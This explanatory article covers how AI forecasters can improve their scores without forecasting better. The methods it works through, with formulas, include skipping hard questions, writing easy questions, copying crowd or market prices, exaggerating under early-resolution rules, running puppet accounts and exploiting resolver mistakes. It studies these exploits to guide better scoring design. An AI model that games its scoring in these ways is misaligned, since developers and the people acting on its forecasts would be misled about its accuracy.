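# How AI forecasters can game the choice and resolution of the questions they are scored on

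## How are forecasts scored, and what does honest scoring assume?

An AI forecaster is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that gives probabilities for future events, such as an 80% chance that a bill passes. Developers score these systems by comparing the probabilities with what later happened, and many now use the same comparison to train them. Gaming the score means improving it without forecasting better. This is possible because the score also depends on how the questions are chosen, worded and resolved. A forecaster that can influence any of these steps, or the event itself, can use that influence to improve its score.

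### One forecast, from question to score

A hypothetical household electronics company has an AI system forecast whether each of its products will ship on time, and its staff read the forecasts.

In March, a manager picks the products worth asking about, including a new thermostat. Whether it will ship "on time" is too vague to judge, so the manager writes a forecasting question, which is a claim about something not yet known, with a date and written rules for deciding the answer. The manager asks whether the warehouse will dispatch the first customer order for the thermostat by 30 June. The rules, called resolution criteria, specify that the warehouse's dispatch log determines the answer. Another manager might have asked whether half of all pre-orders would be dispatched by then, a much harder target for the same product.

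The system reads the production schedule, the suppliers' messages and the history of earlier launches, and forecasts an 80% chance of meeting the launch date. Over the next three months, the parts may or may not arrive. Staff who have seen the forecast may relax, or they may decide that a 20% chance of missing the date is too high and pay for air freight.

On 1 July a resolver has to rule on what happened. Here the resolver is an employee with the log open, and elsewhere it is a committee, a vote, a data feed or another AI model. The ruling, called the resolution, normally agrees with the ground truth, meaning what actually happened, but the two can differ. If the first thermostat left the building at 11 p.m. on 30 June and a clerk logged it the next morning, the product shipped on time but the question still resolves "no".

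### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Only now does the arithmetic start. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Write r for the stated probability of "yes", and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The most common rule dates from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (r − y)²

Lower is better. The forecast of 80% earns 0.04 if the thermostat ships on time and 0.64 if it does not. The main alternative, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that happened:

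Logarithmic score = y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r)

Higher is better under the logarithmic score, and the same forecast scores −0.22 or −1.61, depending on the outcome. The two rules treat confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who gives 95% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.90, and 99.9% would get 0.998, which is hardly any worse. The logarithmic score drops from −3.0 to −6.9 between the same two forecasts, and it falls without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

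What recommends both formulas is that they reward honesty. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability of yes is p but states r. With probability p the Brier score will be (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − p it will be r². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated probability r appears only in the first term on the right. That term is a square, so it is never negative, and it reaches zero only when r = p. Every exaggeration or hedge adds the square of its size: a forecaster who believes 80% and states 95% expects a score worse by 0.0225. A rule whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief is a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score passes the same test. Its expected value, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), has the slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive below r = p and negative above it. (For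 an AI system, "belief" need mean no more than the probability it would give if nothing but accuracy were at stake.)

Better forecasting cannot reduce the other term, p(1 − p). Even a forecaster who knows the true probability exactly must expect a Brier score of 0.25 on a question at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the roll of a die. The right forecast for a six is 1/6, but when a six comes up, that forecast scores 0.69, while a reckless forecast of 100% would have scored a perfect 0. Such luck evens out over many questions, but the p(1 − p) term stays in the average however many there are.

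The unavoidable part of the score therefore depends on the question. When the true chance is 50%, it is 0.25, which is also what a forecaster gets by answering 50% to everything, so perfect knowledge and complete ignorance earn the same score. Suppose the electronics company has two systems. One covers products whose true chance of shipping on time is 50% and always states exactly that, for an expected score of 0.25. The other covers products with a true chance of 90% but states 75%, for an expected score of about 0.11 (an unavoidable 0.09 plus 0.0225 for its error). The worse forecaster gets the better score, less than half the other's. Cruder measures also depend on the choice of questions. Scott Alexander remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a hit rate of 100% is no achievement if the questions are all about whether the sun will rise.

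### Four assumptions

The proof of properness is sound, but it covers a narrow situation. It concerns a question that the forecaster has to answer, it holds p still while r moves, it takes y to be what really happened, and it treats the expected score as the only thing that matters. Spelled out, it needs four assumptions:

1. The set of scored questions is fixed independently of the forecaster. A forecaster who can influence the set can improve its average by skipping the hard questions, while staying perfectly honest on the rest.
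2. The forecaster does not affect the outcome. If people react to the forecast (performative prediction), p changes with r, and the best-scoring statement may be the one that makes the event easier to predict.
3. The resolver reports the truth, independently of the forecaster. Without this, the rule rewards predicting the ruling instead of the event, and rewards swaying the ruling if the forecaster is able to.
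4. The forecaster aims at the best expected score, and not at a rank or a prize. Where only the top places pay, a gamble that worsens the expected score can be worth taking.

The electronics company could easily violate all of these assumptions. Its system might be allowed to skip products that are hard to predict. Staff read the forecasts and act on them, and the employee who checks the log has probably read them too. If the company tries several rival systems for a year and renews the contract of whichever has the best record, the suppliers are competing for first place.

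### Prizes for rank

Competing for first place distorts forecasts. For example, ten forecasters compete for one prize by predicting a fair coin toss, and the organisers break ties by lot. If all ten honestly state a 50% chance of heads, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them states 100% instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever the coin lands heads. This raises their chance of winning to 50%, even though their expected Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.5.

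Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that proper scoring rules give forecasters an incentive to report honestly if each is paid according to their score. They add that when only the best score wins a prize, forecasters can often raise their chance of winning by reporting extreme beliefs. Even if everyone reports honestly, in extreme cases a perfect forecaster has no chance of winning.

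Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, tried to measure how much forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs. They simulated a tournament of five questions under the scoring rule of the forecasting site Metaculus. Each question asked for a quantity, so players submitted probability distributions. Thirty players guessed the true distribution with some error, and one more, the "perfect predictor", knew it exactly. When it reported honestly, the perfect predictor finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, not far above the 10% or so expected by chance for one player among 31. Distorting one of its five forecasts raised the figure to 16.2%, and altering the stated spread on two of them gave the best result, 17.3%.

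Each of these figures comes from 5,000 runs, so sampling noise is about half a percentage point and the gain is real, though slightly overstated because it is the best result from many settings. The perfect predictor had no room to improve its forecasts and gained by making them worse.

The distortion is easier to picture in a version the same authors ran with ten yes-or-no questions. Some skilled players took whichever question stood closest to 50% and moved their answer to 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than any other type of player. Equally skilled players who reported honestly did worst, behind even the unskilled, some of whom got lucky.

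The incentive to distort any one forecast weakens as questions are added, and in the simulations with quantities it had shrunk a good deal by about ten questions. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest replacing fixed prizes with a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets, so that any improvement in expected score raises a forecaster's chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues designed a selection method under which forecasters do best by reporting honestly, and the chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches certainty as the number of events grows. An AI developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the one at the top of a short leaderboard is running a contest for rank, whatever scoring rule the leaderboard uses. This can favour lucky and overconfident versions even if none of them intends to game the contest.

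### Where AI systems meet these scores

Public benchmarks are the most visible case. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one that is almost fully automated. Software collects questions every night from prediction markets, forecasting sites and statistical series. Every second Sunday it draws 1,000 of them, and developers have 24 hours to submit probabilities. It then checks for outcomes every night, computes Brier scores and updates a leaderboard. Every system must answer all the questions, and the software uses a stand-in for any missing forecast.

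The leading AI systems now do about as well on such tests as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding tournament records, although the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. A comparison with newer human forecasts gave a similar result. In the summer 2026 round of a tournament series on Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

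In the spring round, 173 bots competed for $50,000 in prizes by answering questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The prompt that Metaculus published for its own entries includes the full resolution criteria, so a bot given this prompt has the rules for resolving the question when it forecasts, as any careful human forecaster would.

Developers also use the scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a formula scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied this to 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, setting aside 965 of them for testing. One asked whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff. The model wrote eight answers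 to each question using only information available before a cutoff date, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. With the Brier score as the reward, the model's Brier score on the test questions improved from 0.186 to 0.165.

Their set-up is designed around the assumptions behind properness. The researchers chose the questions. The events were over, so no forecast could change them, and a fixed outside resolver supplied the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. The team also dropped a standard step that divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, because that step would make the size of the training signal depend on the other answers in the group as well as the scoring rule. These protections apply only to the training data. They no longer hold once a company uses the finished model on its own open questions and lets staff read the answers,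 and how the model behaves then is a separate empirical question.

Betting markets score forecasters by the money they make or lose. A "yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of about 60%, and a trader who thinks the probability is 70% expects to make ten cents a share before fees. *Prediction Arena* (2026) had six leading models trade with real money for 57 days from January. On the American exchange Kalshi, all six lost money, with losses of 16% to 31%. Specialised systems seem to have done much better since. A startup founder told Alexander, of Astral Codex Ten, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. In September 2026 the investing app Public announced that its users could have AI agents trade on real-world events through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading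 agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Unlike entrants to ForecastBench, traders can choose which questions to bet on.

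## How can a forecaster gain by choosing which questions count?

Forecasters ranked by average Brier score can improve their average by skipping hard questions. The freedom to choose questions does little damage on a betting market, where a trader's score is total profit and skipping a question leaves that total unchanged.

### Skipping the hard questions

A forecaster who knows that an event has probability q, and says so, expects a Brier score of q(1 − q) on it. If the forecaster's average so far is p(1 − p), with p below 50%, a new question is expected to worsen that average whenever q(1 − q) is larger than p(1 − p). Since q(1 − q) is largest at q = 50% and falls symmetrically on either side, this happens exactly when q lies between p and 1 − p. Sempere and Lawsen state as a theorem that a forecaster who wants a low average should skip every question in that range, even when it knows the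 probability exactly.

Suppose half of 100 questions are about events with a 5% chance and half are about events with a 40% chance. A forecaster who knows these probabilities expects a Brier score of 0.0475 on each 5% question and 0.24 on each 40% question, for an average of 0.144. If it answers only the 5% questions, its expected average falls by two thirds, to 0.0475, with no gain in skill. Checking the answers alone would not reveal this selection, because every stated probability is still honest.

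As the forecaster skips questions, its average score falls and the range of questions worth skipping widens. With an average of 0.144, it gains by skipping every question whose probability it puts between about 17% and 83%. Once the average is down to 0.0475, the range is 5% to 95%. Answering a few questions at 1% would lower the average further and make the 5% questions worth skipping too. A forecaster that cared only about its average would end up answering only the question it was most sure of.

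The losses so far are only expected ones, which a lucky forecaster might escape. But if the average is b², with b below one half, a forecast between b and 1 − b worsens it whichever way the event turns out, because the gap between forecast and outcome is always larger than b. With an average of 0.04, this is true of any forecast between 20% and 80%.

Scoring forecasters against the crowd changes which questions are worth skipping. Suppose the ranking uses the average gap between a forecaster's Brier score and the crowd's. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance, a forecaster who knows it will not happen can gain only 0.0025 by forecasting 0%. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by more than 0.05 on average. Correcting the crowd on this question would therefore lower a good forecaster's standing, even though the correction is right and someone may need it.

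Sempere and Lawsen accept that some selectivity is healthy. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises aspiring superforecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to improve their forecasts. That advice makes sense for a person with limited time, but it is a weaker justification for an AI system that can answer a thousand questions overnight. Also, a manager deciding whether to pay for air freight mostly needs help with the products whose outcomes are most uncertain.

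Metaculus ran into the problem when it designed its current rankings. Its Peer score is the forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average of everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100, so zero means average performance. When Metaculus tried ranking users by their average Peer score, the top users had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the top users had answered between 30 and 40. The final version adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until a user's total reaches 40, so someone who averages +60 over ten questions gets +15. Metaculus concedes that an average can still discourage people from answering some questions, since a user averaging +20 over 40 questions has no reason to answer one on which they expect to score +10.

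### Copying the crowd

Adding up scores instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip questions, provided that skipped questions are scored sensibly. A sum of raw Brier scores would favour a forecaster who answered nothing, because zero is a perfect Brier score. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, tournament rank depends on the sum of Peer scores, with zero for each skipped question. Zero is an average Peer score, so forecasters gain by answering any question on which they expect to do even slightly better than average.

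In the spring 2026 tournament for AI bots, for example, Preseen-Chestnut had the second-highest average score among the top ten bots but finished fifth, because its total score covered only about 228 of the 297 questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*).

The trouble with sums is that a forecaster can do better than average without knowing anything. Suppose several forecasters state probabilities r₁, r₂ and so on, and a newcomer submits their mean, m. Whatever the outcome y turns out to be,

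(m − y)² = average of (rᵢ − y)² − variance of the rᵢ

A newcomer who copies the average forecast beats the average forecaster by exactly the variance of the others' forecasts. If three people state 20%, 40% and 60%, a copier who states 40% gets a Brier score of 0.36 when the event happens, while the three average 0.387 (lower is better). When it doesn't happen, the copier scores 0.16 and the three average 0.187, so the advantage is 0.027 either way. If scores relative to other forecasters are summed, copying the crowd therefore always beats leaving a question blank, unless everyone already agrees.

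Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, judged that someone could reach the top 100 within months under an older points system by thoughtlessly copying the crowd's median on every question. Copying is still tempting, since Metaculus reports that its crowd forecast averages a Peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Copying also harms the crowd forecast, because people who copy on hundreds of questions seldom update their forecasts, and the old numbers hold the average in place when news arrives.

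Metaculus limits copying by hiding the crowd forecast for a period after a question opens. In the spring bot tournament, it kept the professionals' forecasts private throughout and closed each question to bots after 90 minutes.

ForecastBench gives some entrants a recent market price in the prompt. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several models simply repeated that price. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. This put GPT-4.5 first among models on market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer models.

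*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses 423,396 resolved forecasts on the benchmark to estimate how well a forecaster would rank by copying the market price given in the prompt. The leaderboard now scores forecasters on the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect forecasts get 100 and answering 50% to everything gets 50. Submitting the price unchanged would earn 70.93 on market questions, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard score no better than that. The benchmark's own baseline models reach 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they score lower than they would by copying it.

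The best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6 in August and the superforecasters' median was 75.6, so both beat the score from copying the market price in the prompt. Dominus then compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. Cassi and the superforecasters do beat the market in a test without that correction, which is reasonable to apply because other people had singled them out beforehand. A rank in the middle of this table is weak evidence of forecasting skill, though none of this proves that any particular entrant copied, since a good independent forecast also resembles a good price.

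Another weakness of relative scores is that they depend on who else takes part. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens many puppet accounts and enters bad forecasts from them, so that the real account looks better by comparison. This helps most on questions few others have answered, and an AI system could run the extra accounts with almost no effort.

### Writing the questions

An AI system that writes its own questions can improve its score by writing easy ones, without skipping any. Suppose the electronics company asks its system to make claims about next quarter's thermostat sales and attach a probability to each. The system's forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 10,000 sales and a standard deviation of 1,000. If it claims that sales will exceed 10,000, it gives a probability of 50% and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If it claims that they will exceed 8,000,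 the probability is 97.7% and the expected score is 0.022. At 7,000, the expected score is about 0.001. All three claims honestly report probabilities from the same forecast, but the ones with better expected scores are less specific and less useful to whoever orders the parts.

A forecaster can also improve its average Brier score by adding easy questions. Ten questions forecast at 50% average 0.25, and adding a hundred claims that the system honestly believes are 99% likely lowers the average to about 0.03. Ordinary question formats can have the same effect unintentionally. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the benchmark Prophet Arena splits a question such as who will win an election into a yes-or-no question for each candidate. An even race between two people, plus eight candidates with no real chance, becomes ten questions with an average score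 of 0.05. Systems that answer all ten can still be compared fairly with each other, but comparing their scores with scores from elsewhere would be misleading. Metaculus gives less weight to questions whose answers are strongly correlated, which limits the reward for being right about one thing many times.

Asking for a full probability distribution would stop the system from picking a convenient threshold for sales, but the question's format would still matter. Metaculus scores forecasts of quantities by the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual value. Some bot makers noticed that the answers to certain questions had to be whole numbers. Their bots put all the density in narrow spikes at those numbers, which raised their scores without improving their predictions of which number would come up. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution" and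 converts such questions to a format with separate whole-number outcomes, as it did with one about Airbus's monthly aircraft deliveries. The bots submit their forecasts through a programming interface, whereas people could hardly have drawn these spikes with the site's sliders.

### Early resolutions

A forecaster who answers every question can still gain by choosing when to forecast. Many sites let people update a forecast until the question resolves, and then average the score over time. When Sempere and Lawsen wrote in 2021, Good Judgment Open, a public site owned by the forecasting company Good Judgment, and several other sites on the same software averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores, then weighted the result by the fraction of the question's lifetime during which the forecaster had a forecast in place.

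The flaw is that a question's life is counted only up to the day it resolves. If a question that could run for 100 days resolves after ten, those ten days get full weight, whereas they would have counted for a tenth if the question had run to the end.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. Call the belief t and the two weeks' share of the year i, so that t = 0.1 and i = 2/52. The forecaster states r for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% from then on. When the event happens, the two weeks are all there is, and the score is (1 − r)². When it doesn't, they are a small part of a long question and contribute only i × r². The expected score is

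t(1 − r)² + (1 − t) i r²

Its slope is −2t(1 − r) + 2(1 − t) i r. Setting this to zero gives the best statement:

r = t / (t + (1 − t) i)

With these numbers r is 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% and says so expects a score of 0.081, and one who believes 10% and states 74% expects 0.026. The shorter the first period, the worse it gets. If the event could only happen on the first day of a two-year question, someone who believed 1% should state about 88%. (The general formula in the paper omits the factor 1 − t, which makes little difference when t is small.)

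This works when an early resolution can only be a "yes", as with many questions, such as whether a minister will resign, two companies will announce a merger, or a war will break out. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on Good Judgment Open about whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office before 23 April 2021. The crowd's forecast started too high and came down later, which is roughly the pattern the flawed rule rewards. One question is weak evidence, and they doubt that anybody was exaggerating on purpose. But forecasters who happened to start high would have scored better, and others may have learned from the feedback. An AI model trained on such a score could learn to exaggerate in the same way.

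The distortion may also have made a well-known technique look more effective than it was. The team that won a forecasting tournament run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA pushed its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing. Sempere and Lawsen show that the flawed score can reward this even when the original forecasts are correct. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards, forecasting 75% instead of 60% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.15. They guess that the effect on the tournament's findings was small. Good Judgment told them it had known about the flaw and raised it during the tournament, but other participants voted against correcting it. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

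Setting each day's weight in advance removes this incentive. The first two weeks of a year-long question then count for 2/52 of the score whenever the question resolves. Both terms in the expected score carry the same factor i, so the forecaster does best by stating r = t. Sempere and Lawsen call this not truncating the participation rate, while Metaculus, confusingly, calls it "score truncation". Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without fixed weights, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later.

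This repair disappoints users. If the landing came early, a forecaster who had predicted it would get a small score, because all the remaining days up to 2030 would count as zero. The Metaculus FAQ has an entry for people who ask why their score was so low when they were right.

Scoring forecasts at only one moment avoids the need for time weights, but gives forecasters no reason to update afterwards. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024) describes a 2024 tournament in which each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the last forecast counted. Benchmarks meant to encourage updates need to average scores carefully. *ForecastGym* (2026) collects repeated forecasts on the same question and averages the Brier score over the scored points in each question's history. This kind of average is safe if the number of points is fixed beforehand, but has the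 early-resolution problem if the points stop when the event happens.

### Questions that drop out

Organisers sometimes annul a question because its wording was unclear or its source vanished. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament. Annulment is harmless if it is unrelated to the outcome, but it can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs if one outcome is annulled more often than the other. Suppose a question asks whether two governments will sign a ceasefire. If they sign nothing, the answer is clearly "no". If they sign something, people may dispute whether it was a ceasefire, and suppose the organisers annul half of these cases. A forecaster who thinks a signing is 30% likely should then expect a scored "yes" 15% of the time and a scored "no" 70% of the time. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore 15/85, or about 18%.

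The general formula resembles the one for early resolutions. If a "yes" gets scored with probability a and a "no" with probability b, the best statement is ta / (ta + (1 − t)b). At the extreme, b is zero: a question with no deadline, such as whether a company will ever be broken up, can resolve "yes" but never "no". Every forecast that gets a score belongs to an event that happened, and stating 100% is optimal no matter how unlikely the event is. Something similar happens when a developer collects the resolved questions from a list whose deadlines are years away. The events that happened are in the collection and most of those that didn't are still pending. (If the forecast decides which action people take, it also decides which questions drop out, a problem that needs separate treatment.)

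A forecaster's own impatience can have the same effect. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% of the site CSET-Foretell on whether the American government would sue a big technology company by early 2025. A "yes" would bring a lot of points soon, but a "no" would take years, and the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". Someone who thinks a "yes" is 30% likely, but gives the late "no" a tenth of the weight of the early "yes", does best by stating 81%.

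ForecastBench partly addresses this problem. Its questions from statistical series ask about values on fixed dates, from a week to ten years ahead, so none resolves early. Karger and colleagues score forecasts on betting-market questions against the previous day's market price until the questions resolve. This keeps pending questions in the average but rewards agreement with the market in the meantime.

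### Making everyone answer the same questions

If every forecaster has to answer every question, none can gain by skipping some, and raw scores are comparable. Sempere and Lawsen suggest this rule, and ForecastBench requires it. But AI systems also miss questions for reasons other than gaming. Metaculus's own bots answered 307 of the 327 spring questions on average and missed the rest because of problems such as outages and badly formatted replies. The organiser then has to fill in the missing forecasts. The rule also prevents a system from declining questions it knows nothing about, even though a refusal could be useful information for a client.

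Entering a stand-in forecast, s, for each skipped question removes the incentive to skip, as long as s contains no information that the forecaster lacks. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a penalty of q(1 − q) from answering honestly and q(1 − q) + (s − q)² from leaving a blank, so skipping never lowers the expected penalty. If s is 50%, skipping a question the forecaster puts at 5% adds about 0.20 to the expected penalty, which is harsh when an outage caused the blank. Sempere and Lawsen propose the crowd's forecast as a gentler stand-in. It penalises forecasters who see that the crowd is wrong and do nothing, but gives no special reward to whoever forecasts first. It also requires a crowd, which a company asking about its own thermostat doesn't have.

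The original ForecastBench rules filled in missing forecasts with 50% for questions from statistical series and with the market price for questions from betting markets. Karger and colleagues expected some people to find this overly generous, but they did not want entrants to gain an edge merely by collecting prices from the market sites. The rules used the price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older. Dominus reports that over 3,175 resolved questions, the newer price has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084 (lower is better). A system that could not look up current prices would therefore have scored better by leaving market questions blank than by copying the price in the prompt. Under these rules, an entry that left every market question blank would have equalled or beaten 239 of the 273 entries on the August 2026 leaderboard on those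 questions. Dominus reports that entrants now need to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that the benchmark fills gaps with 50%.

Requiring a forecaster to answer every question offers no protection if the forecaster helps choose the questions, so someone else has to choose them. ForecastBench's software draws equal numbers of questions from each source and spreads them across topics. The list is deliberately too long for anyone to answer easily by hand in the 24 hours allowed. Metaculus relies on experienced question writers, which costs more than drawing questions from existing markets, but a benchmark that uses market questions is limited to what people like to bet on. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so much of the test consists of events that bettors already consider nearly settled. A company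 could protect itself by having the manager list the products before consulting the system. That protection would weaken if the manager started asking the system which products were worth forecasting.

### Adjusting for difficulty

A leaderboard that runs for years must compare forecasters who never saw the same questions, because new models appear every month and old questions resolve. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that raw scores on FutureX, a live benchmark with new questions every week, aren't comparable from one week to the next, so it compares systems within a week. The alternative is to estimate how hard each question was and subtract that from the score.

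*An IRT forecasting model* borrows the method from educational testing, where statisticians have long had to work out whether a high score reflects an able student or an easy exam. It estimates the forecasters' expertise and the difficulty of the events together. ForecastBench does something similar for its statistical questions. It models each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise, and estimates the effects together. For market questions on its main leaderboard, it uses the market's own Brier score as the difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's score. A forecaster who scores 0.30 where the market scored 0.35 gets −0.05, and one who matches the market gets zero.

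In simulations by the benchmark's makers, the ranking by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Metaculus handles the same problem on its permanent leaderboard by comparing models in pairs and deriving a skill score from the results.

The adjustment removes the reward for choosing near-certain questions, since the market finds those easy too, but a forecaster can still gain by choosing questions. If it knows that the true probability is q when the market price is m, it expects an adjusted score of −(m − q)², so it would do best to answer only where the market is most wrong. Dominus found that the average entrant does best relative to the market where the price is closest to 50% and worst where it is close to 0% or 100%. The difference is 0.035, twice the margin by which the superforecasters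 beat the market. Entrants who could choose their questions would therefore have a reason to pick uncertain ones, the opposite of the incentive under the plain Brier score. Among the strongest entrants, the difference is only 0.013. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from an easier mix of questions and found an effect of 0.0006, far too small to matter.

The published index also has problems. To turn an adjusted score back into a familiar number, the benchmark adds the average difficulty of all market questions, which rose by 37% between April and August 2026. The superforecasters' index on market questions therefore fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score hadn't changed. The Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that taking a square root means the Brier Index may not be a proper score, but says this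 doesn't affect the ranking. It would matter if a developer used the index of each answer as a training reward. The index for a single question is 100 minus the gap between forecast and outcome in percentage points, so a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely gets the highest expected score by stating 100%.

No adjustment can make up for a lack of shared questions. GPT-4.5 came out seven months after the superforecasters' only round and shares no questions with them, so the two can be compared only through other models that share questions with each. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that this is extrapolation rather than a head-to-head comparison. The firm sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. The institute planned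 a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

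## How can question wording and the judge of the outcome be gamed?

Even if every forecaster answers the same questions, their scores depend on how a resolver judges each outcome. A forecaster can raise its score by predicting the resolver's mistakes, exploiting loose wording, or influencing the resolver.

### The event, the criteria and the ruling

A forecast is scored only on the resolver's ruling, which can differ from what happened or from what the resolution criteria literally require. For the thermostat that left on time but was logged the next morning, the criteria require a "no". If the employee who checks the log remembers seeing the van leave and enters "yes", the ruling matches the event but violates the criteria, and the forecast is scored against "yes".

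AI resolvers can misread criteria too. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), AI models settled old questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. One question was whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album. The criteria concerned words in the lyrics, but one model took "Star" to be a performer and ruled "no", whereas Kalshi had ruled "yes".

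Let e₁ be the chance that the resolver rules "no" on an event that happened, and e₀ the chance that it rules "yes" on one that didn't. A forecaster who believes the event has probability p should expect a "yes" ruling with probability

p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting their honest probability of the outcome being scored. Here that outcome is the resolver's ruling, so the best report is the probability that the resolver will rule that the event happened. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening and the resolver rules wrongly 10% of the time whether or not it happens. The best report is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%, and about two thirds of that comes from the resolver's mistakes. Anyone who takes 14% as the chance of the event will think the event nearly three times as likely as it is.

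Stating 5% instead of 14% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0081, but the penalty consistently favors 14%, so training on many such rulings can teach a model to report that number. The logarithmic score penalizes confident forecasters more heavily. If the resolver errs 1% of the time, a forecaster who correctly states 99.99% expects a score of −0.093, while one who states 99% expects −0.056 (higher is better). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rulings are wrong at a constant rate, capping forecasts in this way can score better than reporting them honestly.

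An organiser who knows the error rates can correct for them. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula which, for the Brier score, replaces the usual penalties with these:

Ruled "yes": [(1 − e₀)(1 − r)² − e₁r²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Ruled "no": [(1 − e₁)r² − e₀(1 − r)²] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

In the example, a forecaster who states 5% gets 1.015 after a "yes" ruling and −0.11 after a "no". These rulings have chances of 14% and 86%, so the average score is 0.0475, the same as with an infallible resolver. Stating 14% now gives a worse average, 0.0556. However, the scores are noisier, because the two possible scores for the 5% forecast are 25% further apart than before.

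The correction assumes that the organiser knows the resolver's error rates for each question and that the forecaster cannot change them. The organiser could estimate an average rate by having people check a sample of rulings, but a forecaster could still gain on the kinds of question where the resolver errs more often than average.

### Predicting, exploiting and influencing the resolver

A forecaster can predict a resolver's mistakes without contacting the resolver, and the 14% is a sincere forecast of the ruling. A forecaster can also learn to do this without planning to. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine training a model to answer questions about what happened inside a guarded vault, with people supplying the training answers from camera footage. Training might produce a model that reports what it has worked out about the vault, or one that predicts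 what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both fit the training answers equally well if the people are always right. Once the people make a mistake, the model that imitates them fits better because it reproduces the mistake. Training a forecaster on a fallible resolver's rulings similarly rewards it for predicting the resolver's mistakes.

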